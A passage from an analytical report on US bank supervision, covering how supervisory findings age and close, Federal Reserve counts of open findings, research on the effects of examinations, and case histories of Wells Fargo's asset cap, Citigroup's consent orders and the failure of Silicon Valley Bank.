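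Older data are more limited. In 2019, GAO studied findings from 2012 through 2016 and judged the agencies' records reliable enough to show general trends in the number of findings and how long they took to close. Only the OCC's records could also show how many findings had led to enforcement actions. GAO measured speed by the average number of days to closure for the most common types of MRA at the OCC and the Federal Reserve. This average leaves out findings that have not closed, so it is not comparable with the later estimates. Concerns about managers' ability to control risk were already frequent in those years.

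### Why a finding gets old

The age of a finding is the time between the supervisor issuing it and closing it. Age alone reveals little about how the bank responded. If the OCC had closed Larkfield's finding only when it ended the consent order in the fall of 2029, the finding's age would be between two and three years. That figure would not show that the bank had reported a correction that did not work, or that it had taken on more risk while the finding was open.

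Some problems do take a long time to correct. Federal Reserve examiners told GAO that a bank's managers may need one or two annual examination cycles just to understand a problem's root cause. Examiners can require temporary safeguards to control the risk until the permanent repair is ready. A bank that adds manual checks while it replaces a faulty system is much better protected than one that does nothing, even if their findings have been open for the same length of time.

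Neglect is easier to identify when the bank has promised a date for fixing the problem. All the OCC findings in GAO's sample had such a date. At the Federal Reserve, 30 of the 100 findings for which a date was applicable had none, and the Fed's policy at the time required one only for MRIAs. GAO had picked banks with many findings, so the sample was not representative, but it shows that the records needed to identify neglect were sometimes missing from the start.

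Promised dates also give a rough idea of how much of the time a finding stays open should go to the planned repair. In the FDIC part of the sample, the median time from the finding to the promised date was 202 days at large banks, 169 at regional banks and 105 at small ones. An estimated one in five findings at the FDIC's larger banks was still open after two years. The two figures come from different sets of findings, so the gap between them does not measure delay, but it suggests that optimistic promises, missed dates and slow checking by the supervisor account for much of the time in the slower cases.

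The Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) documents delays in checking banks' corrections. It examined 15 findings at 13 large banking organizations. Six of the findings came from "horizontal" reviews, in which examiners compare the same activity at several banks. Examiners closed one of those six about six weeks after the bank submitted evidence of its correction, and the other five after several months. They had usually waited for the next annual horizontal review, and closing a finding then required agreement among the examiners assigned to the bank, the leaders of the review and a separate oversight group.

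Fifteen hand-picked findings can't show how common these delays were, although several staff members said they were frequent. The banks may have caused some of the delay, because examiners often had to ask them for more information. Of the nine findings from reviews of single banks, six were still open, and the three closed ones showed no pattern. More worryingly, the Federal Reserve could not easily tell how much of a finding's age was its own fault. When a senior officer asked for a report on the time between a bank's submission and the examiners' validation, staff had to gather the information by hand.

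Slow validation can be dangerous as well as irritating. A bank that believes it has fixed a problem may stop working on it, and if the fix was inadequate, the weakness may remain until examiners check.

Premature closure is the hardest failure to find in the data because a finding whose correction lapses soon after an examiner closes it still counts as a quick closure. The agencies' new reliance on banks' internal auditors makes such cases more important to track. A Federal Reserve official told the Federal Reserve OIG that, as a rough benchmark, supervisors review an audit department's effectiveness once every three years. A department could therefore become less effective well before supervisors stopped relying on its work. The OIG suggested more frequent reviews.

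### What a falling count means

The Federal Reserve publishes the number of findings open at the end of each year. Its June 2026 report gives these totals for the end of 2025, counting MRAs and MRIAs together:

| Group | Organizations | Open findings | Average per organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight largest US banking groups | 8 | 121 | 15.1 |
| Other US groups with $100 billion or more in assets | 16 | 162 | 10.1 |
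| Foreign banks with $100 billion or more in US assets | 17 | 174 | 10.2 |
| US regional groups, $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | 154 | 1.6 |
| US community groups, under $10 billion | 3,316 | 1,007 | 0.3 |

Technology and operational risk, including cybersecurity, was the largest category of findings at community and regional banks. Open findings at both groups fell in 2025 to roughly their level before the bank failures of 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. Open findings at large institutions fell in the second half of the year.

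The number of open findings can fall even if banks aren't fixing problems faster. Suppose a supervisor begins the year with 100 open findings, issues 30 more and ends with 60, so 70 were removed during the year. Banks may have corrected all 70, or they may have corrected 30 while the supervisor decided that the other 40 should never have been findings. The total can also fall because the supervisor issues fewer new findings or closes a backlog of findings that banks had already corrected.

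The Federal Reserve adopted new supervisory principles in October 2025 under which examiners give less priority to procedural and documentation shortcomings. In early February 2026, the Fed told banks that examiners would review outstanding findings, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026). Examiners could keep a safety-and-soundness finding open, close it because the bank had corrected it, downgrade it to an observation, or eliminate it because it did not fit the new principles. They set aside borderline cases for further review. They finished the first phase in March and aimed to complete the rest by mid-year.

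Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the results before Congress. In *Statement by Michelle W. Bowman* (2026), she said that many of the old findings concerned procedure or documentation rather than threats to a bank's soundness, and that others held smaller banks to practices suited to the largest ones. If she is right, dropping those findings does little harm and lets banks and examiners concentrate on serious risks. Outsiders can't check, however. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) describes supervisors closing "a number of" corrected findings and closing or downgrading some others, but gives no figure for either group. Findings about procedure can also matter, because weak record-keeping can be an early sign that managers do not know what risks the bank is running.

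The review began in February 2026, so it can't explain the decline through the end of 2025. The new principles might explain some of it, but they arrived late in the year, and American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* found it unclear how much they had affected the totals. An earlier Federal Reserve report, released on December 1, 2025, showed declines among banks of all sizes. National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Reports Decline in Open Supervisory Findings Across All Bank Portfolios* (2025) linked these declines to both changed examination priorities and banks' continuing work on corrections. Remediation therefore probably contributed to the 2025 decline. The totals for 2026 will be much harder to interpret.

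The share of large institutions that the Federal Reserve considers "well-managed" is another common indicator with the same problem. It rose in January 2026 after the Fed changed the definition of the term. The FDIC has also been shifting its examiners' attention from banks' risk management processes to material financial risks, which could reduce the number of new findings.

The reviews will also distort future estimates of how long findings stay open. An analyst who repeated GAO's work and counted every closure as a correction would see an apparent burst of corrections in early 2026. Findings that examiners dropped under the new principles should instead count as cases with an unknown outcome, like those still open when the data end. Agencies would have to record why each finding closed, and outside analysts would need access to those records.

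### Whether supervision and orders change what banks do

These figures don't show whether escalation makes a bank correct a weakness sooner. GAO found that the OCC generally followed its own escalation policy. GAO identified no case in its sample where the OCC's criteria appeared to call for escalation and the OCC failed to act. In one case GAO described, a community bank's annual examination had produced several findings about poor risk assessment and credit risk management. About three months later, examiners looked at the bank's financial technology business, found two violations of law and escalated earlier findings to an informal enforcement action. The bank submitted a safety and soundness plan but failed to comply with it and kept expanding the business aggressively. The OCC then moved to a formal action.

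GAO presented this as timely and appropriate escalation, and procedurally it was. But an agency can follow its escalation ladder without getting the correction it wants. Here, the private steps had not stopped the bank from expanding, and GAO's account does not cover what happened after the formal action.

The number of enforcement orders doesn't establish whether escalation works either. Campbell (2026), in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity*, reported that public enforcement by the federal bank regulators had fallen steadily over the previous decade, under both Democratic and Republican administrations. Fewer orders could mean that banks were correcting their findings earlier or that supervisors were tolerating more problems.

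Comparing banks under orders with other banks is also misleading because supervisors give orders to banks with persistent problems. Those banks will usually look worse afterward even if the orders help. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in supervision that were not caused by the banks' condition.

The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and examiners spend more hours on the largest banks in each district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks near the top of one district may therefore receive more attention than a similar bank in a district with many larger ones. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) matched such banks and found that those near the top of their district had less risky loans, less volatile results and less sensitivity to downturns in the industry. They did not grow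 more slowly or earn less, which counts against the common complaint that close supervision holds banks back.

In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. Examinations became less frequent. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that institutions in the affected district took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere and that their failures were more costly. This is good evidence that supervision restrains banks, and it is directly relevant to plans to cut supervisory staff, although the case is old and extreme and savings institutions had recently gained new freedom to take risks.

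An examiner's strictness matters as well as the amount of attention a bank gets. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) compared the same banks under each. Federal examiners downgraded ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Under federal examiners, the banks also reported worse loan quality, higher capital ratios and lower returns. The worse loan quality probably reflects franker reporting more than worse lending, since loans are unlikely to deteriorate each time a federal examiner arrives. State examiners partly offset the downgrades by upgrading ratings more often, so a bank that expects a lenient examiner next year has less reason to make a lasting change.

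The evidence on formal orders is more mixed. A 1989 law began requiring US bank regulators to publish them, and *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compared orders from before and after the change. Once orders were public, regulators issued more of them and intervened sooner. Banks under orders improved their capital ratios and loan quality but lost uninsured deposits, particularly when the media covered the order. Failing banks also failed faster. The law passed during a wave of failures among savings institutions, which makes it harder to attribute these changes to publication, but Kleymenova and Tomy tested for this and concluded that it did not drive their results.

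This last study makes it risky to apply evidence about public orders to private findings. Public orders seem to work partly because depositors and the press react to them, and neither knows about a confidential MRA. The evidence on examiners' hours and strictness is a closer match, but more hours and stricter examiners bring more questions, more findings, more meetings with the board and a greater chance of a bad rating. None of the four studies separates the effect of the written finding from the rest. Findings might be enough to get most banks to fix their problems, with orders reserved for the few that ignore them. Or banks might respond mainly to the threat of a downgrade, in which case a finding with no likely consequence would achieve little.

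The Federal Reserve's 2026 review could help separate these possibilities. In close calls, examiners presumably kept some weaknesses as binding findings and changed similar ones at similar banks to observations. If banks corrected both kinds equally often over the next few years, the binding label would appear to add little. Examiners did not choose at random, so the comparison would be imperfect, and only someone with access to the confidential records could make it.

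## Wells Fargo and Citigroup: orders that lasted for years

Outsiders can rarely follow a finding from the examiner's first letter to its end. Wells Fargo is an exception because, after its sales scandal, the OCC reviewed its own supervision of the bank, the Treasury Department's inspector general audited that supervision, and both parties' staff on a House committee published what they had learned from internal documents. Less is public about Citigroup, but its 2020 orders, which were still in force in late 2026, show how supervisors treat a very large bank that falls behind on an order without a similar scandal.

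### A finding closed too early

For years, Wells Fargo pushed its branch staff to sell every household eight products, such as checking accounts and credit cards. Some employees who could not meet their targets opened accounts without telling customers, forged signatures, or moved customers' money into accounts they had never requested to make the accounts look genuine. Colleagues reported them through EthicsLine, the bank's internal hotline. From 2005, the bank's directors received regular reports in which sales violations were the largest category of hotline complaint, according to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017).

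The OCC knew about the complaints by the end of 2009. That December, an examiner read that the hotline had received 521 allegations of sales violations in the first nine months of the year, according to Treasury OIG's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020). On January 13, 2010, examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, the executive in charge of the branches, about roughly 700 cases. She replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. The OCC's reviewers found no evidence that the examiners then looked for the cause or asked the bank to analyze it.

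On March 22, 2010, the OCC issued an MRA that required Wells Fargo to have a bank-wide system for managing complaints. This is the earliest dated finding in the case, and it was reasonable, because a good system could have exposed the unauthorized accounts. But the examiners did not address the letter to the board, identify the cause of the weakness, or name the people responsible for correcting it. The bank built a central complaints process that left out reports from its own employees, which were the best evidence of the problem.

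The correction was due on April 18, 2011. The OCC extended the deadline three times, finally to January 2014, and closed the MRA in October 2013. Treasury OIG reported that examiners closed it because the bank had met the most important requirements as originally written, though the OCC's expectations for such systems had since risen. The OCC review concluded that the MRA was closed "without being fully corrected". By both accounts, work remained, and examiners moved it into a broader MRA about compliance risk, with a deadline of January 2016.

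The deadline for a correction first due in April 2011 had therefore moved back by almost five years, and the OCC had not escalated at all. In statistics like GAO's, the original finding would count as closed after three years and seven months. The OCC's reviewers recommended that examiners follow each problem until it is effectively corrected, instead of folding it into a higher-level finding.

### Why examiners did not look further

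The OCC twice planned work that might have revealed the cause. It scheduled for July 2011 a 66-day review of how the bank paid employees below executive rank, but OCC managers replaced this with a 20-day look at how the bank's auditors covered pay. In 2013, short-staffed examiners gave the branch bonus scheme only a high-level review, and in January 2014 they told the bank they had found nothing in it to encourage aggressive selling. By then, the *Los Angeles Times* had published two articles about employees opening accounts without permission, and the OCC added a review of sales practices to its plan for the following fiscal year.

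Examiners gave Treasury OIG several explanations. They considered sales practices a low risk because checking accounts don't cause banks to fail. The OCC's present focus on material financial harm would tend to reinforce that judgment. The bank said it had dismissed 30 people, which seemed trivial in a workforce of about 200,000. The OCC set its examination plan 6 to 18 months ahead, and senior officials had to approve changes. The examiner in charge had also canceled examinations to free staff for two earlier consent orders, one on money laundering and one on mortgages. An order can therefore make it harder for examiners to notice new problems at the same bank.

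The bank also misled its supervisors. In a 2020 agreement with the Justice Department, Wells Fargo admitted that leaders of the branch business had impeded OCC examinations in February and May 2015 by playing down the pressure to sell and the scale of the misconduct. The OCC later alleged that the branch business had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 employees a year for sales misconduct. Examiners had found senior managers' explanations "reasonable and unrehearsed", in Treasury OIG's words, but had not tested them against the complaints themselves.

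### The 2016 orders

The OCC issued its first MRA about the oversight of sales practices on April 3, 2015. It sent the letter to Tolstedt, whose division was at fault, rather than to the board. On May 4, the City of Los Angeles sued the bank over the unauthorized accounts, and examiners immediately began a review of sales practices across the whole bank. On June 26, they issued five more MRAs, covering the message from senior management, central oversight, complaints, controls in the branches and internal audit. They addressed these to John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive, although OCC policy required them to address MRAs to the board or one of its committees.

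The OCC acted publicly on September 8, 2016, issuing a cease-and-desist order with the bank's consent and fining it $35 million. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law, issued its own consent order and fined the bank $100 million. The bank paid another $50 million to settle with Los Angeles. According to Wells Fargo's *Board Report*, the directors learned only from these settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations.

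The OCC issued an order almost six and a half years after its finding about complaints, but only 17 months after its first finding about sales practices. Most of the delay therefore came before examiners had identified the right problem, so a firmer rule for escalating old findings would have helped only partly. Such a rule might have forced someone to ask in 2011 or 2012 why the complaints system was late, but examiners would not have learned from it what the complaints contained.

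The OCC did not bring charges against individual executives until January 2020, when it charged five and announced settlements with others, including Stumpf.

### When a consent order is not met

The 2016 OCC order required the bank to repay customers, hire an independent consultant, and set up a program to detect and prevent abusive selling. Wells Fargo repeatedly sent its supervisors inadequate plans, according to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the parent company, had been writing confidential letters about weak risk management since 2013, also without success.

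The OCC could have asked a federal court to enforce its order. Neither it nor the Federal Reserve publicly did this with Wells Fargo, or later with Citigroup, and they instead added further orders and penalties. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve issued an order that limited Wells Fargo's total assets. The order also required the parent company's directors to make sure that the bank complied with the 2016 orders, which two other agencies had issued. On April 20, the OCC and the CFPB issued new orders on compliance. OCC (2018) described "reckless unsafe or unsound practices" in the bank's compliance program, and in a companion order the OCC fined the bank $500 million, 14 times the 2016 penalty.

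### How the asset limit worked

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total assets at their December 31, 2017 level, about $1.95 trillion. Starting on June 30, 2018, the Federal Reserve measured compliance each quarter by averaging the bank's assets over that quarter and the previous one. If assets averaged $1.93 trillion in the spring, for example, they could average $1.97 trillion in the summer.

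Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). But once its assets reached the limit, it had to remove a dollar of assets for every dollar it added. The limit effectively ruled out acquisitions, according to American Banker's *Fed's stinging Wells rebuke puts all banks on notice*. Because the limit was fixed in dollars, it became more restrictive each year as prices rose and competitors grew.

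To end the limit, the bank had to complete these steps:

1. Submit two plans within 60 days, one to make the board's oversight more effective and one to improve how the firm managed compliance and operational risk (the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems).
2. Obtain written acceptance of both plans from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the head of supervision in Washington.
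3. Carry out the plans and pass a review by outside experts, to the satisfaction of the same two offices.
4. Receive written notice that it had met all these conditions.

The order also required a second outside review once the improvements were part of the bank's ordinary operations, to judge whether they worked and would last. The law firm Paul Weiss noted in its summary of the order that lifting the limit depended only on the first review. The Federal Reserve could therefore let the bank grow again while keeping the rest of the order in place.

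The first review was due by September 30, 2018, so the Federal Reserve evidently thought the limit might last less than a year. Wells Fargo (2018) announced that it was confident it would satisfy the order, but the limit lasted seven years and four months.

### What the limit cost, and how it differs from a fine

By one measure, the asset cap cost Wells Fargo about $39 billion in profits, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). That estimate depends on a guess about how fast the bank would otherwise have grown, and a bigger bank with poor controls might have lost some of the money. But even if the estimate is several times too high, the cap cost the bank far more than the fines did. Spread evenly over the cap's 88 months, $39 billion is about $440 million a month, a little less than the OCC's entire penalty of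 April 2018.

Once a bank has paid a fine, further delay costs it nothing unless the supervisor imposes another. A growth limit makes each month of delay expensive without any new decision by the supervisor, and the bank can end that cost only by doing the required work. The limit also stops a badly controlled bank from getting larger, which a fine does not. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said the order would ensure that the bank did not expand until it could do so safely.

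The limit also has drawbacks. The supervisor can't choose how much it will cost the bank, since that depends on interest rates, competitors and the demand for loans. Customers can lose out if the bank turns away their business to stay under the limit. The limit also gives managers a reason to care more about getting it lifted than about repairing the weakness, and the House Financial Services Committee majority staff concluded that key leaders at Wells Fargo did so. The outside reviews were a safeguard against a superficial repair, though the bank commissioned them, from experts the Reserve Bank found acceptable.

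### From the limit to release

In March 2020, more than two years after the limit was imposed, Wells Fargo had still not submitted fully satisfactory plans, which had been due within 60 days. The House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020) reported that regulators had typically received "a plan for a plan", often late or incomplete. Republican staff concluded that the bank was no closer to complying with its orders in March 2019 than in 2016.

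Each party's staff had political reasons to blame the other side's regulators, so the two reports' agreement that the plans were bad is fairly strong evidence. The parties disagreed about the cause. Maxine Waters, the committee's Democratic chair, had called Wells Fargo too big to manage, whereas the Republicans blamed its leaders and a structure that let each business line run itself. The bank's chief risk officer, who had come from JPMorgan Chase, an even larger bank, told the committee that size mattered less than the ability to find and fix problems.

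When the Federal Reserve announced the limit, it also announced that the bank would replace four directors during 2018, though the order itself did not require this. Timothy Sloan, a longtime insider who had succeeded Stumpf as chief executive in 2016, kept his job. In March 2019, he told the House committee that the bank was complying with its plans. The OCC immediately said publicly that it was disappointed with the bank's performance. The next day, the bank disclosed that it had awarded Sloan $18.4 million for 2018, including a $2 million bonus, and the Federal Reserve responded that it expected boards "to hold management accountable". Sloan announced his departure later that month.

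His permanent successor, Charles Scharf, came from outside the bank. In March 2020, Joseph Otting, the head of the OCC, said that Scharf's attention to regulatory matters was encouraging but that much work remained, according to regreport.info's *House Financial Services report faults regulators, Wells Fargo for poor response* (2020). The OCC ended its 2016 order in February 2024. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* (2025) lifted the asset limit on May 30, 2025, and Federal Reserve (2026) announced the end of the whole 2018 order on March 5, 2026, after the second outside review. That left Wells Fargo with one regulatory order, down from more than a dozen, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

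Some critics thought the Federal Reserve removed the limit too soon. In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats, Waters and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision unwarranted and urged the Federal Reserve to reverse it. But Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, described the removal as "successful remediation to the required standard". Barr opposed several of the other changes made in 2025, when the agencies were loosening supervision generally, so his support suggests that Wells Fargo had met the conditions and did not just benefit from the looser approach.

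### Citigroup's slower repair

Citigroup's controls and data were unreliable, a less dramatic problem than Wells Fargo's and probably more typical of a very large bank. A bank that can't trust its records can't be sure how much it has lent to a particular borrower or whether its reports to supervisors are correct.

The agencies have not published the date of their first confidential finding about Citi's data. In a 2013 order on Citi's defenses against money laundering, the Federal Reserve found that the company "lacked effective systems of governance and internal controls" in that area, according to Banking Dive. The order, which lasted 11 years, covered only part of the later problem, but it shows that supervisors had concerns about Citi's controls well before 2020.

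In the summer of 2020, Citi mistakenly sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. On October 7, the OCC and the Federal Reserve each issued a consent order requiring a broad overhaul of the bank's risk management, data and internal controls, and the OCC fined it $400 million. American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action* describes the orders as following the payment, but the agencies treated the weaknesses as long-standing, so the error was at most a trigger. Neither order limited Citi's total assets, but the OCC required Citi to get its approval for significant acquisitions and reserved the right to restrict the bank's business if progress was too slow.

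The Federal Reserve found in a 2023 examination that Citi had not done enough to correct its deficiencies, according to Banking Exchange. In July 2024, the two agencies fined Citi a total of almost $136 million. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, admitted that the bank had not moved quickly enough in areas such as data quality.

The OCC also amended its 2020 order. American Banker's *Citi freed from an 11-year-old Fed enforcement action* reported that the amendment required Citi to have a formal process for checking whether it was devoting enough money and staff to the repairs, and gave it until mid-August to file a plan for that process. If the bank fell short, it could face limits on dividends and other payments to shareholders, according to the Reuters reporter Schroeder. This threat was more precise than an asset limit because it would have cost shareholders money without making the bank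 turn away borrowers. The OCC's policy on persistent weaknesses, then in force, would also have supported limits on growth.

The OCC ended the amendment in December 2025, after 17 months. OCC (2025) gave a general reason, that the bank's safety and compliance no longer required the amendment. That month, Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve had closed three confidential notices about Citi's management of trading risk. Citi (2025) announced that most of its repair programs were "at or nearly at target-state".

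Both 2020 orders remained in force, however. In October 2026, Citi aimed to give regulators an internal audit of its work by the first quarter of 2027, hoping they would lift the orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Citi's third-quarter profit had jumped despite the orders, according to Almazora's *Citi sees Q3 profit jump as wealth unit books record $38B* (2026). But the orders did affect the debate over whether Citi should expand. Senator Warren argued in July that its size and compliance record should make it reconsider any major acquisition, according to Law360's *Citi Should Be Shrinking, Not Shopping, Sen. Warren Says*.

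### How long each stage took

| Bank | Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | First finding, on complaints, to first OCC sales-practices order | March 2010 to September 2016 | 6 years 5 months |
| Wells Fargo | First finding on sales practices to the same order | April 2015 to September 2016 | 1 year 5 months |
| Wells Fargo | OCC sales-practices order to release | September 2016 to February 2024 | 7 years 5 months |
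| Wells Fargo | Federal Reserve order to end of asset limit | February 2018 to May 2025 | 7 years 4 months |
| Wells Fargo | Federal Reserve order to full release | February 2018 to March 2026 | 8 years 1 month |
| Citigroup | First public order on weak controls (money laundering) to the broad 2020 orders | 2013 to October 2020 | About 7 years |
| Citigroup | 2020 orders to fines for slow progress | October 2020 to July 2024 | 3 years 9 months |
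| Citigroup | 2020 orders to release | October 2020 onward | 6 years by October 2026, and unfinished |

The Citigroup figure for the time before the 2020 orders is only roughly comparable to the Wells Fargo figure, because it starts from an order on a narrower subject rather than from a confidential finding. For both banks, the years under an order mattered at least as much as the years before it. Escalating sooner would have exposed the problems earlier, but each bank would still have taken a long time to fix them.

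At Wells Fargo, the private findings led to new policies and committees but did not stop the sales abuses. The first clear change in conduct followed the lawsuit and the public orders. By April 2017, the bank had abolished its sales goals and replaced the leaders of the branch business. Its risk management improved much later, and the best evidence suggests this began after Sloan left in 2019. By then, the bank had spent a year under the asset limit, faced a hostile congressional hearing and been publicly criticized by two supervisors. The record does not show which of these mattered most to the board.

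Citi's turning point is harder to identify. The bank had already spent almost four years on the repairs when the agencies fined it in 2024, and it says they were already its top priority. The OCC dropped the amendment 17 months later. The second round of pressure may have worked, but steady progress on the repairs may have led to the same result anyway, or the OCC may have become more lenient.

### Do only growth limits move a very large bank?

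Wells Fargo offers some support for this view. Confidential letters from two agencies failed for years. The $35 million fine was tiny for a bank with almost $2 trillion in assets, and the 2016 order did not lead to acceptable plans. The bank eventually satisfied the order that included the limit, but some orders without one stayed in force considerably longer. Federal Reserve (2025) announced the end of two mortgage-related actions from 2011, which had lasted more than 13 years.

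But the dates suggest that the limit alone didn't force the repair. More than two years after the Federal Reserve imposed it, the bank's plans were still inadequate. If the cost of the limit had been enough, progress should have begun while Sloan was in charge. More plausibly, the limit made failure costly enough for the board to accept new managers, and those managers knew how to do the work. Barr's statement similarly credits management, board oversight and strict supervision.

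Citi is also a partial counterexample. With no limit on its assets, it progressed far enough in about six years for the OCC to withdraw the 2024 amendment and for the bank to prepare its final audit. Wells Fargo took longer than that to obtain its release. The comparison is loose because the two banks had different weaknesses, and because Citi's managers had watched what happened to Wells Fargo and knew that supervisors could limit their bank's growth too. Two banks are too few to separate the effect of a growth limit from that of a believable threat of one.

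### Were the demands too broad and the checks too slow?

Banks and their lawyers often explain long orders differently, saying that supervisors demand too much and then take too long to approve the banks' work. The 2018 order was broad, covering the board's work, firm-wide compliance and operational risk, data, pay, and repayments to harmed customers. Each plan needed approval from two offices of the Federal Reserve, which could also order extra reviews.

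The number of demands may have been a problem too. Haslett and Duren's *Reconsidering regulatory warnings* quotes the banking lawyer H. Rodgin Cohen, who had seen MRAs at larger institutions "soaring" even as banks' finances improved. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that a large bank could have 100 or more open findings at a time, and that making the board review each one was distracting. But Haslett and Duren also report that the OCC's count of MRAs fell in 2017 to its lowest level since 2006, so the volume was not rising everywhere.

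The old mortgage actions are the best evidence that regulators lift orders slowly. One concerned lending at a former subsidiary of Wells Fargo, and it is hard to see what continuing weakness there could have justified keeping it until 2025. Keeping old orders in place can do harm, since earlier orders had taken examiners away from other work while the sales scandal was growing.

This explanation leaves much of the delay unexplained, though. Until 2020, supervisors were rejecting Wells Fargo's plans because they were late or incomplete, according to both parties' staff. Breadth may have made the plans harder to write, but other large banks already had the kind of central risk management that Wells Fargo lacked. Fraser conceded that Citi had been too slow on data. The most damaging decision in either case was the OCC's quick approval in 2013, when it closed the complaints finding before the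 work was finished.

For 2020 to 2025, it is much less clear how much of the time Wells Fargo spent on repairs and how much the Federal Reserve spent checking them. Federal Reserve (2025) stated that it had reviewed the bank's work and the outside assessments, then made its own assessment, but gave no dates for any of these. Citi did not expect to finish its internal audit until around the start of 2027, so supervisors were not yet delaying approval of a finished repair. If the orders remain in force long after supervisors receive that audit, the complaint about slow checking will be much stronger.

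## Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank: findings that never became orders

Wells Fargo and Citigroup spent years under public orders, but Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed two days apart in March 2023, before their supervisors had completed any enforcement action over the weaknesses that caused their failures. Examiners had recorded concerns about both banks' funding since 2018, and the two banks had about 80 open findings between them when they failed.

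### How the banks failed

SVB, based in Santa Clara, California, held the deposits of technology start-ups and their investors. The Federal Reserve and the state supervised it jointly. According to GAO (2023), its assets grew from $56 billion at the end of 2018 to $209 billion at the end of 2022. It invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it was selling about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on March 10. California closed it on March 10.

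SVB owned bonds it could have borrowed against, but it could not turn them into cash in time. It had pledged little collateral to the discount window, the Federal Reserve's lending facility for banks that need cash, and had never tried a test loan there, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG is SVB Financial Group, the bank's parent company), a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. The weakness invented for Larkfield is almost the same. Examiners had told SVB in November 2021 that it had not tested its emergency funding properly. Better preparation might not have saved the bank from such a fast run, but the Federal Reserve thought the lack of it may have hastened its failure.

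Signature, a New York bank supervised by the FDIC and the state, lent mainly on commercial property and had taken large deposits from cryptocurrency companies. About 90% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. A run on the bank began on March 10, after the trouble at SVB, and its managers struggled to work out how much they needed to borrow. The state closed it on March 12.

Published estimates of the loss differ by a factor of seven. In late March 2023, the FDIC expected the two failures to cost the Deposit Insurance Fund $22.5 billion, of which $20 billion was for SVB. In November 2024, GAO reported an estimated net loss to the fund of $3.2 billion. The later figure probably leaves out money that the FDIC was collecting from other banks. The government had guaranteed even the uninsured deposits at both banks under an exception for threats to the financial system, and the law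 requires the FDIC to recover the resulting losses through a special charge on the industry. If the later figure does leave out that money, $22.5 billion is the better rough estimate of what the failures cost in total, and $3.2 billion is roughly the part that the fund itself had to absorb.

### Silicon Valley Bank's record

Outsiders can follow this case closely because the Federal Reserve released its confidential letters to SVB after deciding that the public interest outweighed the usual secrecy. The table combines the open findings listed in the Federal Reserve's review with the rating changes and the steps toward enforcement, for both the bank and its parent.

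| Date | Subject of findings | Findings still open at failure | Rating or enforcement step |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to February 2021 | Technology, data and vendors | 7, including 3 MRIAs | Overall rating 2, liquidity 1 |
| May 3, 2021 | – | – | Ratings unchanged |
| During 2021 | Technology | – | Staff tell the bank to expect an MOU, then drop it |
| August 17, 2021 | Lending | 2 | – |
| November 2, 2021 | Liquidity | 6, including 2 MRIAs | Officials consider a downgrade and postpone it |
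| May 31, 2022 | Board, risk management, internal audit | 3, all MRIAs | – |
| June 24, 2022 | Money laundering and sanctions controls | 2 | – |
| June 30, 2022 | – | – | Overall rating cut to 3, management to 3, liquidity to 2 |
| July 21, 2022 | – | – | Bank's board hears the ratings; staff then start on an MOU |
| August 17, 2022 | – | – | Letter confirms the ratings and announces the MOU |
| August 19, 2022 | Loan losses under stress | 1 | – |
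| October 7, 2022 | Access to computer systems | 4, including 2 MRIAs | – |
| November 15 and 21, 2022 | Interest rate models; trust services | 2 | Officials plan to cut the market risk rating to 3 |
| December 21, 2022 | Information security and systems | 3, including 1 MRIA | – |
| January 31, 2023 | Outside suppliers | 1 MRIA | – |
| March 10, 2023 | – | 31 in total, including 12 MRIAs | Bank fails with the MOU still in draft |

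The total of 31 excludes four findings on consumer compliance. The Federal Reserve reports 31 findings open at the end of 2022, but its list includes one from January 31, 2023, so the year-end number was probably 30, which matches GAO's figure for 2022. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) repeats the Federal Reserve's statement that SVB had three times as many findings as the average of its peers. Federal Reserve officials also told GAO this, comparing SVB with the average bank in their program for institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. Such a bank would have had about 10 findings.

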